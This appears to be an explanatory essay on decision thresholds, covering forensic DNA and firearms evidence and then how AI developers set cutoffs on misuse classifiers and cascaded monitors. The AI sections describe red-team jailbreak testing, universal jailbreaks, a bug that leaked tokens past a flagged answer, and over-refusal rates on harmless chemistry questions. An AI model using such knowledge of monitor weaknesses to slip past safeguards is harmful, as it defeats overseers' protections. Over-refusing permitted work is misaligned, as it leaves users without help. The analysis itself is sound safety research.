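In February 1987 someone stabbed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in New York. Police found what looked like blood on the wristwatch of a suspect, Joseph Castro, who said the blood was his own. Lifecodes, a DNA testing company, reported that it matched Ponce's.

After a twelve-week pretrial hearing on the DNA evidence in *People v. Castro* (1989), Judge Gerald Sheindlin accepted that a laboratory may first call a match by eye, as Lifecodes did, as long as measurement then confirms it. He wrote that if the measurements contradict the visual match and nobody can explain why, the laboratory should report an exclusion. Thompson reports that, according to the defence experts, Lifecodes had ignored differences between bands that were larger than its own numerical limit.

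The experts also disagreed about which dark marks were bands of human DNA. One probe showed three bands for Ponce and five for the blood on the watch. Lifecodes attributed the extra two to contamination, probably bacterial. If they were human, the blood came from somebody else. Further tests might have settled this, but Lifecodes hadn't run them, and Sheindlin ruled the result inconclusive.

Eric Lander, a mathematician and geneticist, was one of the defence experts. They accused Lifecodes of counting faint bands that helped incriminate Castro, ignoring bands that would have helped clear him, and inventing reasons to fit the case. According to BioWorld, Lander wrote in *Nature* that year that a clinical laboratory had to meet higher standards to diagnose strep throat than a forensic laboratory did to put a defendant on death row.

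Lander and two other scientists, one of them a prosecution witness, also testified that a laboratory must use the same rule to declare a match and to calculate how rare the match is. Suppose a wide window includes 6% of the bands in a reference database and a narrow one includes 2%. Multiplied across four bands, the chance of a coincidental match is about 1 in 77,000 with the wide window and 1 in 6.25 million with the narrow one. A laboratory that uses the wide window to declare a match but the narrow one to calculate its rarity makes the evidence look 81 times as strong as it is. Sheindlin found that Lifecodes had used different rules for the two steps. He also noted that its tolerance of "three standard deviations" from the average of two bands allowed the bands to lie up to six standard deviations apart.

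Two scientists who had testified for the prosecution met privately with two of the defence experts, and the four issued a statement that the data were not reliable enough to support a match. Sheindlin barred the evidence that the blood was Ponce's but admitted the undisputed evidence that it was not Castro's. Castro later pleaded guilty, and some commentators took this as proof that the critics had exaggerated. Thompson replies that a right answer doesn't make a careless method rigorous.

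### The FBI's window and the National Research Council

The FBI used a computer to locate and measure bands, but Thompson writes that every forensic laboratory let analysts override the computer and move a band, and kept few or no records of it. In *State v. Despain*, an Arizona case, a court ordered the FBI to rescore its films without manual changes. Under the same match window, the computer's measurements would have produced an exclusion where the FBI had reported a match based on measurements the analyst had changed.

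In *United States v. Yee*, defence experts examined an unpublished study in which the FBI had profiled 225 of its own trainees twice. Many of the trainees did not match themselves. The FBI replied that it had not analysed the two sets of samples under identical conditions. The geneticist Daniel Hartl, a defence expert, also argued that the FBI's match window was about twice as wide as it should be and produced too many false matches. Narrowing the window would have made even more trainees fail to match themselves, so only better measurement could reduce both kinds of error.

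The prosecution answered that the exact width hardly mattered, because profiles from different people rarely come close on several probes at once. This persuaded the magistrate, and the court admitted the evidence, although he criticised the "remarkably poor quality" of the FBI's work. Ian Evett, who co-wrote the British review of the sixteen-point rule, objected to rigid cutoffs of any width. He called it "quite illogical" that evidence should switch at one point from strongly incriminating to exonerating.

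The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, issued its first report on DNA evidence in 1992. The Council wanted laboratories to base their match windows on repeated tests of samples from the same person, prepared separately under typical forensic conditions. Lifecodes had used fresh, clean blood, which gives less varied results than an old stain. The Council also asked for standard procedures, accreditation and proficiency tests, with the error rates from those tests disclosed to juries. Thompson, Mueller and Krane quote the report in *Forensic DNA Statistics* as requiring anyone who reports a match to also give a valid estimate, or at least an upper limit, of how often such matches occur.

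The 1992 report proposed a deliberately cautious way to calculate that frequency, and drew so much criticism that the Council formed a second committee. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025) recounts that the second report concluded in 1996 that the usual calculation was generally sound for broad population groups, and added procedures for subgroups. Lander and the FBI's Bruce Budowle had already declared the dispute over in a joint article in 1994.

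### Two cutoffs for a weak peak

Laboratories then adopted a method that copies the DNA many times before measuring it, so that tiny traces are enough. It examines shorter repeats and names each variant, or allele, by its number of repeats. An instrument draws each allele as a peak on a chart. Analysts can usually tell a 12 from a 13 without a length tolerance, but they have to decide whether a small peak is real and whether another is missing. Many laboratories use two cutoffs for this, both in units of fluorescence:

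1. The analytical threshold separates signal from noise. The analyst ignores any peak below it.
2. The stochastic threshold warns of missing data. When a sample contains little DNA, the copying step can by chance miss one of a person's two alleles, which analysts call dropout. If a single peak is below this threshold, its partner may have dropped out. If it is above, the analyst assumes that the person inherited the same allele from both parents.

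Coble, Bright and colleagues (2015), in *Inter and intra-variation observed from a NIST interlaboratory study on DNA mixture interpretation*, give an example with an analytical threshold of 30 and a stochastic threshold of 150. Suppose a stain from one person shows a single peak at some location, for allele 12. Suspect A has alleles 12 and 14 there, and suspect B has two copies of 14.

| Height of the peak | What the rules imply | Suspect A (12, 14) | Suspect B (14, 14) |
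|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Noise, so no information | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| 32 | Allele 12 present, partner possibly missing | Not excluded | Excluded |
| 145 | Allele 12 present, partner possibly missing | Not excluded | Excluded |
| 155 | Two copies of allele 12 | Excluded | Excluded |

Four extra units of peak height exclude suspect B, and ten exclude suspect A. The difference between 32 and 145 affects neither suspect. A laboratory examines many locations, so one peak rarely decides a case, but in a weak sample many peaks can fall between the two cutoffs.

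Laboratories choose these numbers themselves and are supposed to justify them with experiments. The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2016) audited the Austin police DNA laboratory, which had based its stochastic threshold on the measured quantity of DNA in the sample. The commission found that the laboratory's validation studies lacked the data to support this, and that the suspect's or victim's known profile was driving decisions about whom to include, much as Mayfield's print had shaped the FBI examiner's reading of the Madrid print.

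### The same mixtures in 108 laboratories

Mixtures of several people's DNA are harder to interpret because a small peak may be noise or part of a minor contributor's profile. In each of two studies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent many laboratories the same data. In 2005, 69 laboratories interpreted four two-person mixtures, and NIST found wide variation within and between laboratories (Coble 2015, *Variation in DNA Mixture Interpretation*). In 2013, 108 laboratories interpreted five mock cases, some with three or four contributors.

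One of the 2013 cases mixed three people's DNA in a ratio of about 6 to 1.5 to 1. A substantial number of laboratories wrongly excluded the two minor contributors. Coble and colleagues also report that, of eight analysts in a single laboratory, four excluded the smallest contributor, three called the evidence inconclusive and one included the person. Six included the main contributor, but their figures for the strength of the evidence ranged from 1 in 9.4 to 1 in 4.1 quintillion.

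For the fifth case, DNA from a ski mask, NIST combined equal amounts of DNA from four people whose alleles overlapped so much that the mixture looked like two people's. It wanted to see how many laboratories would call the mixture too complex to interpret. It gave them the profiles of two real contributors and one person whose DNA was not in the mixture. Sixty-nine percent of the laboratories included the non-contributor, 25% answered "inconclusive" and 6% excluded the person. Some laboratories reported that 1 in 9 people would fit the mixture equally well, while others reported as few as 1 in 344,000.

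Different cutoffs can explain only part of this, because laboratories also used different statistics. Coble and colleagues blame one in particular, the share of the population that cannot be ruled out as contributors to the mixture. Analysts often used it instead of working out who had contributed what. In another case, every laboratory had to use a stochastic threshold of 150, but two still relied on peaks below it.

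### Likelihood ratios in place of a line

Many laboratories have since turned to software that calculates a likelihood ratio, the measure used above for fingerprint identifications. For DNA, it is the probability of the observed peaks if the suspect contributed, divided by their probability if an unknown person did. The weight given to a peak then rises gradually with its strength, with no sudden change at 150. Kaye links the move to this software to the growing use of DNA testing on minute samples, which often contain DNA from more than one person.

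Suspect A's single peak shows how this works. Let d be the probability that any one allele drops out at this strength of signal, and suppose that allele 12 makes up a fraction p of all alleles in the population. If the stain is A's, allele 12 appeared and allele 14 dropped out, which has probability d(1 − d). An unknown person could have two copies of 12, with probability p², or one copy and a different partner that dropped out. Ignoring a few rarer possibilities, the likelihood ratio is

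d(1 − d) / [p² + 2p(1 − p) × d(1 − d)].

If p and the dropout probability are both 10%, the ratio is 3.4, which mildly supports the stain being A's. If the dropout probability is 1%, the ratio is 0.84, close to neutral. At 0.1%, the ratio is about 0.1, so the peak is about ten times as likely if the stain is someone else's. Peaks of 145 and 155 would have nearly the same dropout probability and so nearly the same ratio.

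People still have to make choices before and after the calculation. For instance, an analyst has to assume how many people contributed DNA. In one set of tests by Cybergenetics, which sells the program TrueAllele, the software interpreted each item twice, first assuming one unknown contributor and then two. Someone must also decide when a run is good enough to use, because the program uses random sampling and its results vary. *Pushing the Limits of TrueAllele Casework* (Greenspoon, 2013) describes the checks at Virginia's state laboratory, which counted two match statistics as agreeing if they were within two log units, or a factor of 100 if the scale is the usual base 10.

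Cybergenetics claims that its program gives every laboratory the same answer from the same data. This would be a great improvement on the NIST results, but the company has an interest in the claim, and consistent answers can all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

A laboratory that reports likelihood ratios can still apply cutoffs when it writes its report. It may set a minimum ratio and report anything weaker as inconclusive, or translate the ratio into words. If "strong support" begins at 10,000, practically equal ratios of 9,900 and 10,100 get different descriptions. The court still has to reach a verdict, so likelihood ratios move part of the decision from the laboratory to the judge or jury.

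### Firearms and "sufficient agreement"

A firearms examiner fires the suspect gun into water or cotton, recovers the bullet and compares it with the one from the crime scene under a double microscope. *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* (Monson, Smith and Bajic, 2022) describes two stages in this comparison. The examiner first checks design features, such as calibre and the number of grooves, and eliminates the gun if they differ. If they match, the examiner compares the fine marks that arise by chance in manufacture and use.

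The "sufficient agreement" standard mentioned earlier applies at this second stage. Under the theory that the examiners' professional association adopted in 1992, agreement is sufficient when it is similar to that seen in marks known to come from the same source and exceeds the best agreement known between marks from different sources. The theory gives no number for either comparison, and an examiner who has seen a closer match between marks from different sources should require more agreement than one who hasn't.

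Some examiners instead count consecutive matching striae, which are fine parallel scratches that line up in unbroken runs on both bullets. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, written for American judges, includes this method in its guide to firearms evidence. The best-known version, which Alfred Biasotti and John Murdock proposed in 1997, requires one run of six matching lines or two separate runs of three when the marks have measurable depth, and one run of eight or two runs of five when the marks are flat. Counting runs makes sense because isolated lines often line up by chance, while long runs seldom do. But the examiner still decides what is a line and whether two lines match, so the rule has the same weakness as counting fingerprint points.

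### PCAST's demand for error rates

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed several forensic methods. Lander, the defence expert from *Castro*, co-chaired the council and led the working group. The council argued that when a method depends on judgment, only tests on cases with known answers can show whether it works. It concluded that firearms analysis "currently falls short of the criteria for foundational validity", because it had found only one appropriately designed study and wanted at least one more to show that the result was reproducible.

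The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) objected that the report cast an unfavourable light on commonly used disciplines, including the analysis of complex DNA mixtures. The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA, 2016) complained that the working group included no forensic scientists and that Lander sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Those complaints may be a reason to check the report carefully, but they don't affect how many adequate studies existed. The FBI raised a more relevant objection, that the council might have overlooked some studies, as PCAST acknowledged in an addendum answering its critics.

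The US Department of Justice later rejected the report's reasoning altogether. It denied that comparing features is a kind of measurement science, and it denied that only studies meeting PCAST's full list of design criteria could establish error rates. It was responding partly to several courts that had cited PCAST when limiting what firearms examiners could say about the source of a bullet or shell casing. Even so, Monson and colleagues point out that courts have consistently admitted firearms testimony.

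A study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory tested 173 examiners on difficult comparisons with known answers. For bullets, the false positive rate was 0.66% and the false negative rate 2.87%. For cartridge cases, the rates were 0.93% and 1.87%. If these figures are right, false identifications are rare. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* disputes the methods of all such studies so far. Much of the dispute is about one of the answers examiners can give, "inconclusive".

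### Whether "inconclusive" is an error

In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) recalculated the bullet results under several rules. They separated the examiners who sometimes eliminated a gun because of its fine marks from those who never did. For the first group, the published rates imply roughly 77 false identifications, 5,723 inconclusive answers and 4,200 correct eliminations per 10,000 comparisons of bullets from different guns.

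| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 77 ÷ 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Left out | 77 ÷ 4,277 | 1.8% |
| Counted as errors | 5,800 ÷ 10,000 | 58% |

The original study counted inconclusive answers as correct, which gives the lowest error rate. Leaving them out can produce a meaningless rate. For examiners who never eliminated a gun on fine marks, the rate becomes 100%, because every definite answer they gave about a different-source pair was a false identification. Some of these examiners may have been following laboratory policy. The FBI, whose examiners did not take part, forbids such eliminations unless the examiner has access to a gun of the same make and model.

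Scoring every inconclusive answer as an error is too harsh, since a bullet may carry too few marks for anyone to decide. In that case, "inconclusive" is a useful answer between a match and a non-match, much as an AI developer's fallback is an option between refusal and full access. But scoring every inconclusive answer as correct is too lenient, because an examiner could get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" every time.

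Luby and Kadane suggest looking at which examiners answer "inconclusive" and on which items. The bullets are probably the reason if all examiners are undecided about the same ones, and the examiners are if a few are undecided about everything and the rest about nothing. The proposed measure divides the variance between examiners by the sum of the variances between examiners and between items, and treats that share of inconclusive answers as potential errors. In the fingerprint accuracy study described earlier, most examiners were undecided about 50% of the time. In the bullet study, some never answered "inconclusive" and others did so more than 90% of the time. Most saw only 15 or 30 pairs, so chance accounts for some of the spread, but their personal thresholds probably differed a good deal too.

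An answer of "inconclusive" is also evidence about the suspect. Examiners in the bullet study gave it for 22% of same-gun pairs and 66% of different-gun pairs, so it was about three times as likely when the bullets came from different guns, although the word probably sounds neutral to a jury. Heike Hofmann and colleagues, in work summarised by CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre, propose counting it as an elimination. For the examiners in the table, this would leave the false positive rate at 0.8% but raise the false negative rate from about 4% to 25%.

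A laboratory can report "inconclusive" to avoid admitting a mistake. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) describes a case at the Washington, DC, crime laboratory, where examiners rechecked a disputed identification and agreed that the cartridges came from different weapons. After meeting with managers, they reported "inconclusive" instead. An audit found that the managers had acted to conceal the errors.

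Examiners may also answer "inconclusive" more often when they know they are being tested. In a survey by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022), firearms examiners said they gave that answer in 20% of casework. In the bullet study, about half of all answers were inconclusive, though the study was deliberately difficult and most of its pairs came from different guns. The Houston crime laboratory offers a more direct comparison because it mixes unannounced mock cases into its normal work. Undark (2026) reports that when examiners recognised a mock case, as they sometimes did, they appeared less likely to identify or eliminate a gun and more likely to answer "inconclusive". If that pattern holds elsewhere, examiners are more cautious in the announced tests used to measure error rates than they are in real cases.

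## How cutoffs are set on AI misuse classifiers

A refusal filter's cutoff is a number in a program, so it applies equally to test requests and real ones, unlike a firearms examiner's unwritten threshold, which may shift between a test and a real case. The cutoff's effect depends on the scores it is applied to. Those scores come from training on many examples, which are based on written rules about what counts as harmful. A developer therefore determines what the filter refuses through both the rules and the cutoff.

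Anthropic has described the process from start to finish for its Constitutional Classifiers, in one paper from 2025 and another from 2026.

### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* includes one for chemical weapons. The harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The much longer harmless list includes school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products. It also includes requests that are harmful in other ways, such as creating a fake ID, because this classifier isn't meant to catch them.

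A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests for the items on both lists and answers them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software adds variants by translating the examples, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. One reads the request, and the other reads the answer as it appears and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes the cutoff, the system stops the answer.

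Including examples from the harmless list in training also improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. Anthropic sets the cutoff by limiting false alarms, which may explain the gain. A classifier that confuses drain cleaner with nerve agents needs a high cutoff to stay within the limit, and a high cutoff lets more attacks through.

The scope of the rules also affects how many people the filter inconveniences. Classifiers trained on the chemical weapons constitution raised refusals on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, by 0.38 percentage points. The same training method gave a false positive rate of about 1.74% with a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

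### Choosing the cutoffs

The expected-cost rule would have required Anthropic to say how many wrongly blocked users are as bad as one missed attack. It did something else, which was to fix the number of false alarms it would tolerate and then look for the cutoffs that caught the most attacks. The researchers tried many pairs of cutoffs, one for each classifier, and kept the pair that blocked the most attempts in a collection of jailbreaks while staying within three limits:

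- on longer WildChat conversations, at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the model had without classifiers
- on single WildChat messages, a false positive rate of at most 5%
- on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, at most 5 percentage points more false positives

The two cutoffs had to be chosen together because the system blocks an exchange if either classifier flags it. A strict classifier on requests uses up part of the allowance for blocked exchanges, leaving less for the classifier on answers.

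Choosing a false-alarm limit of 0.5% instead of 0.1% or 2% is still a value judgment, but it is easier than weighing false alarms against missed attacks. A company can count the users it turns away, but it can only guess at the harm a successful attacker would do. However, even if the next model is ten times as dangerous, a 0.5% limit allows the same rate of false alarms until someone changes it.

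An overall limit also says little about any particular group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports these false positive rates for the chemical weapons version:

| Harmless material | False positives from the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points above the unguarded model |
| Chemistry-related WildChat conversations | 3.4 percentage points above the unguarded model |
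| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26% |

A typical Claude.ai user would hardly notice this filter, but it would block about one in four GPQA-style chemistry questions. The researchers found that larger classifiers did better on such questions at the same level of robustness, so they attribute the problem to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. If they are right, changing the cutoff can't solve it.

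### What the 2025 tests covered

In the best-known result from 2025, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and none found a single strategy that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The version with the 0.38-point increase in refusals came later and was tested against automated attacks instead. Anthropic had therefore not yet shown that one system could withstand thousands of hours of human attack while refusing few requests. In the public challenge of February 2025, one of the four people who passed all eight questions did so with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

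The 0.38-point increase in refusals is also uncertain. Anthropic measured it on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals, and the company reports that it was not statistically significant. The 23.7% increase in computation was more certain.

During the human tests, a participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming mistake unrelated to the cutoff. The mistake let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

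### Several thresholds in a cascade

For the 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the classifier on requests with one that reads each answer together with the request. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation than the old pair. To reduce the computation, they added a simpler classifier in front of it, an arrangement engineers call a cascade. The simpler classifier checks every exchange and passes on only the ones it flags.

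The saving is easy to calculate. Let the expensive classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. The cheap one cost about a third of that and flagged about 10% of traffic, so the average cost was

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the first stage accounts for 77% of this. They then replaced that stage with the linear probe described earlier, which needs almost no extra computation because it reuses numbers the protected model has already computed. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so average computation fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of its previous level. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% extra computation.

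A cascade needs at least two cutoffs, and they serve different purposes. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computation and leads to a refusal only if the second stage also flags the exchange. In the final system, about 109 of every 110 flags from the probe led to no refusal. An attack missed at the first stage can't be caught later, because the exchange never reaches the second classifier. If the first stage catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 94%. If the first stage catches only 80%, the cascade can't catch more than 80%, however accurate the second stage is.

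In a cascade of classifiers, it is sensible to set the first cutoff using harmful examples and the second using harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues did this in their first cascade, setting the first cutoff low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing, and the second so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat on its own.

In the final system, the second decision combines both scores:

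final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are logits, which run from negative to positive, with zero meaning a 50% chance of harm. Suppose the system refuses when the final score exceeds zero. If the probe's score is 2, the second classifier's score must be above about −2.4 for the system to refuse. If the probe's score is 4, anything above −4.9 is enough. The higher the probe's score, the lower the second classifier's score can be and still lead to a refusal. Changing the weights would therefore change which requests the system blocks, even if both cutoffs stayed the same. The main text of the paper gives the weights but not the cutoffs.

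### How much better the 2026 system is

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation, with the older design as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
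| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a cheap first classifier | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues built a system with the older design and set its cutoffs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. More of the reduction therefore seems to come from the choice of cutoffs and better training than from the cascade. The final system refused more traffic than the two systems before it, though it used much less compute and was apparently harder to break.

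The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on it, and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and the chance of finding one or none would still have been about 12%. These figures assume equally skilled testers and equally hard questions, but the bounties and questions changed. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade.

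The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of "shadow deployment", in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. Such a trial is a good way to measure a rate this low, because a sample of 5,000 conversations, the size used in 2025, would contain only two or three refusals.

### Four categories of cyber use

Biology and chemistry classifiers can at least start from a treaty's list of substances. Cybersecurity has no such list, and defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 are supposed to distinguish:

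| Category | Examples | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
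| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with any blocks likely to be false positives |

Anthropic puts a technique in the first category when it offers much more to attackers than to defenders. Setting a cutoff for the second category is harder. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, may send exactly the same request as a criminal, and no cutoff can separate identical requests. Anthropic writes that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which a classifier usually can't verify from the text.

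The boundary between the second and third categories depends on what other companies' models can do. Finding a software flaw is high-risk if Fable 5 can do it and other widely available models can't. When a competitor releases a model that can, the same request should move to the low-risk category, even though the rule hasn't changed. The trained classifier won't reflect this until Anthropic updates it.

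Most of the safety margin lies in the third category. The margin reduces misses and limits the damage from small jailbreaks. Anthropic explains that a technique that gets slightly past the filter will often unlock only requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. Reaching the dangerous material takes a stronger attack. However, a wide margin also blocks ordinary work that falls inside it.

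Anthropic describes the size of the margin only in words, saying for example that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. A security engineer can learn from the categories which kinds of work Anthropic wants to allow, but not whether the filter blocks 10% or 60% of low-risk requests.

Developers have a reason to keep some of this information secret, and *Constitutional Classifiers* omits certain details for security. But readers would learn almost nothing from a cutoff such as 0.7 alone, because its meaning depends on the scale of the scores. They would learn far more from the share of each category that the filter blocks.

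### Fallback as a third option

When a request to Fable 5 or its successors falls back to a weaker model, the user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, while biology and chemistry requests go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's private reasoning instead of sending them to another model.

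The cutoff should be lower when flagged requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused. If missing a harmful request is 200 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, then under the expected-cost rule a developer should block any request with more than about a 0.5% chance of being harmful. If a fallback answer bothers the user only a tenth as much as a refusal, a miss is 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and the cutoff drops to about 0.05%. A developer that offers a decent fallback can therefore justify flagging many more requests, but only if the weaker model cannot provide the dangerous help itself or has a filter that stops it.

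The same request can therefore be subject to different cutoffs on different models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has no biology fallback, because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. If the flagged material stays in the conversation, it may trigger another fallback when the user switches back to the stronger model.

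Anthropic charges customers for some requests that its system blocks before any answer appears, but only in biology, the development of advanced AI models, and attempts to copy a model's reasoning. Anthropic says its false positive rates were lowest in these areas as of September 2026. This implies that the rate was higher for cybersecurity, though Anthropic gives no figures for that area.

### OpenAI's layers around GPT-6 Astra

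OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) introduces GPT-6 Astra as the first model the company judged to have reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. According to the model's system card, a document on its tests and safeguards, OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests. It does this training separately from the classifiers so that the model and the classifiers are less likely to make the same mistakes. For higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor Astra's internal activity. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to continue.

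Every conversation also passes through a two-stage cascade. The first stage only decides whether the topic is sensitive, which means biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It is meant to over-flag, since homework on cell division is as much about biology as a question about growing a pathogen. The second stage is a "safety reasoner", a language model that decides which part of a written list of threats an answer falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. The wording of this list mostly determines what is blocked, whereas Anthropic's system uses a numerical cutoff for this.

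OpenAI has released a similar reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges content against a written policy. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate on difficult subjects.

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it argued that a yes-or-no choice between answering and refusing suits dual-use subjects badly, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one is not. It instead trained the model to give as helpful an answer as the safety policy allows. The threshold then applies to the amount of detail in an answer, which is harder to measure than whether the model refused.

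The most informative published figures for Astra come from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, which tested it with safeguards on:

| | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra refused more of the harmful requests than Sol did, but also nearly five times as many benign ones. If each model's harmfulness scores for harmful and benign requests follow two bell curves of equal width, the averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart for Sol and 2.6 for Astra. On that assumption, the two systems were about equally good at distinguishing the requests, and Astra refused more because it had a lower threshold. A refusal from Astra was therefore weaker evidence of harm, with a likelihood ratio of about 18, compared with 66 for Sol.

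OpenAI's own tests, which cover the model's trained behaviour without the surrounding filters, suggest the opposite. Unsafe answers to the most severe biology requests fell from 5.7% for Sol to 0.2% for Astra, while unnecessary refusals of benign ones rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%. By the same bell-curve calculation, added strictness alone would have left about 3% of the answers unsafe, so training seems to have improved the model's judgment on those examples. The two tests used different questions, and SecureBio also counted partial refusals. Together, the results suggest that Astra is both stricter and better at recognising plainly severe requests, with less improvement on harder cases.

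Catch rates reported alone are less useful. In testing for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that its safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts from testers attempting tasks related to novel biological threats. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards* gives 84% for an earlier OpenAI monitor on another set. Readers can't tell from these figures whether the later monitor was better, because the prompts differ and the matching false positive rates are missing.

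OpenAI also applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk, and Anthropic says it is starting to consider signs of an account's trustworthiness. Both developers run separate programmes that loosen the limits for vetted users. Stricter treatment makes sense if the base rate of dangerous requests is higher among suspicious accounts.

### A cutoff with a guaranteed error rate

Anthropic's limits describe how its classifiers performed on particular sets of examples. The real error rate can be higher, partly because a developer who tries many settings and keeps the best one benefits from some luck. In one set of experiments, for instance, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights on the same attacks they used to report the results, although equal weights did nearly as well for their best combination.

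A statistical method called conformal prediction can put a firm limit on the false positive rate. Suppose a developer wants to block at most 0.05% of harmless requests. After training the classifier, the developer draws 9,999 harmless requests at random from recent traffic and scores them. It then sets the cutoff at the fifth-highest score and blocks anything above it.

To see why this works, add the next harmless request to the list, making 10,000. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from first to last. The filter blocks it only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. In general, with n sample requests and a cutoff at the k-th highest score, the chance of blocking a new harmless request is at most

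k / (n + 1).

The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor or its scores aren't real probabilities, though a poor classifier misses more attacks. The developer doesn't need to check all 9,999 requests by hand, because only a harmful request near the top of the list could move the cutoff.

The 0.05% is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. For any one sample, the true rate could easily be as low as 0.02% or as high as 0.1%. A developer that wants to be at least 95% sure of staying under 0.05% should set the cutoff at the second-highest score instead of the fifth-highest, and accept more misses.

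The guarantee depends on new requests coming from the same source as the sample. This assumption fails if a product attracts a different kind of user, and it may fail when the underlying model changes. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the internal patterns differ. The guarantee also applies to requests on average, not to each group, so a filter could meet it while blocking a quarter of advanced chemistry questions. A developer can calibrate a separate cutoff for chemists if it can recognise their requests and has enough of them.

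The same calculation works for misses. With 199 harmful examples, a filter that blocks everything at or above the tenth-lowest score will miss at most 5% of new harmful requests from the same source. But attackers look for requests unlike the ones the developer has collected, so this guarantee is much weaker than the one for false alarms. Developers can make their tests more realistic by keeping all examples of certain attack types, or all attacks from certain people, out of the training data. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic set aside 5,681 attempts built from techniques that it had left out when augmenting the training data. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes only on attacks from people who had contributed nothing to the training set. Both tests show how well a cutoff works against new attackers, although neither can include techniques that nobody has invented yet.

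## How capability thresholds for AI models are set

Developers set capability thresholds by reasoning about how a catastrophe could happen, because they have too few past models to find the thresholds by experiment, as they can with a filter's cutoff. Many publish that reasoning as a policy. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them contain capability thresholds.

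### From a feared harm to a finding

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gets from a harm to a decision in six steps:

1. OpenAI names the harm it wants to prevent, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
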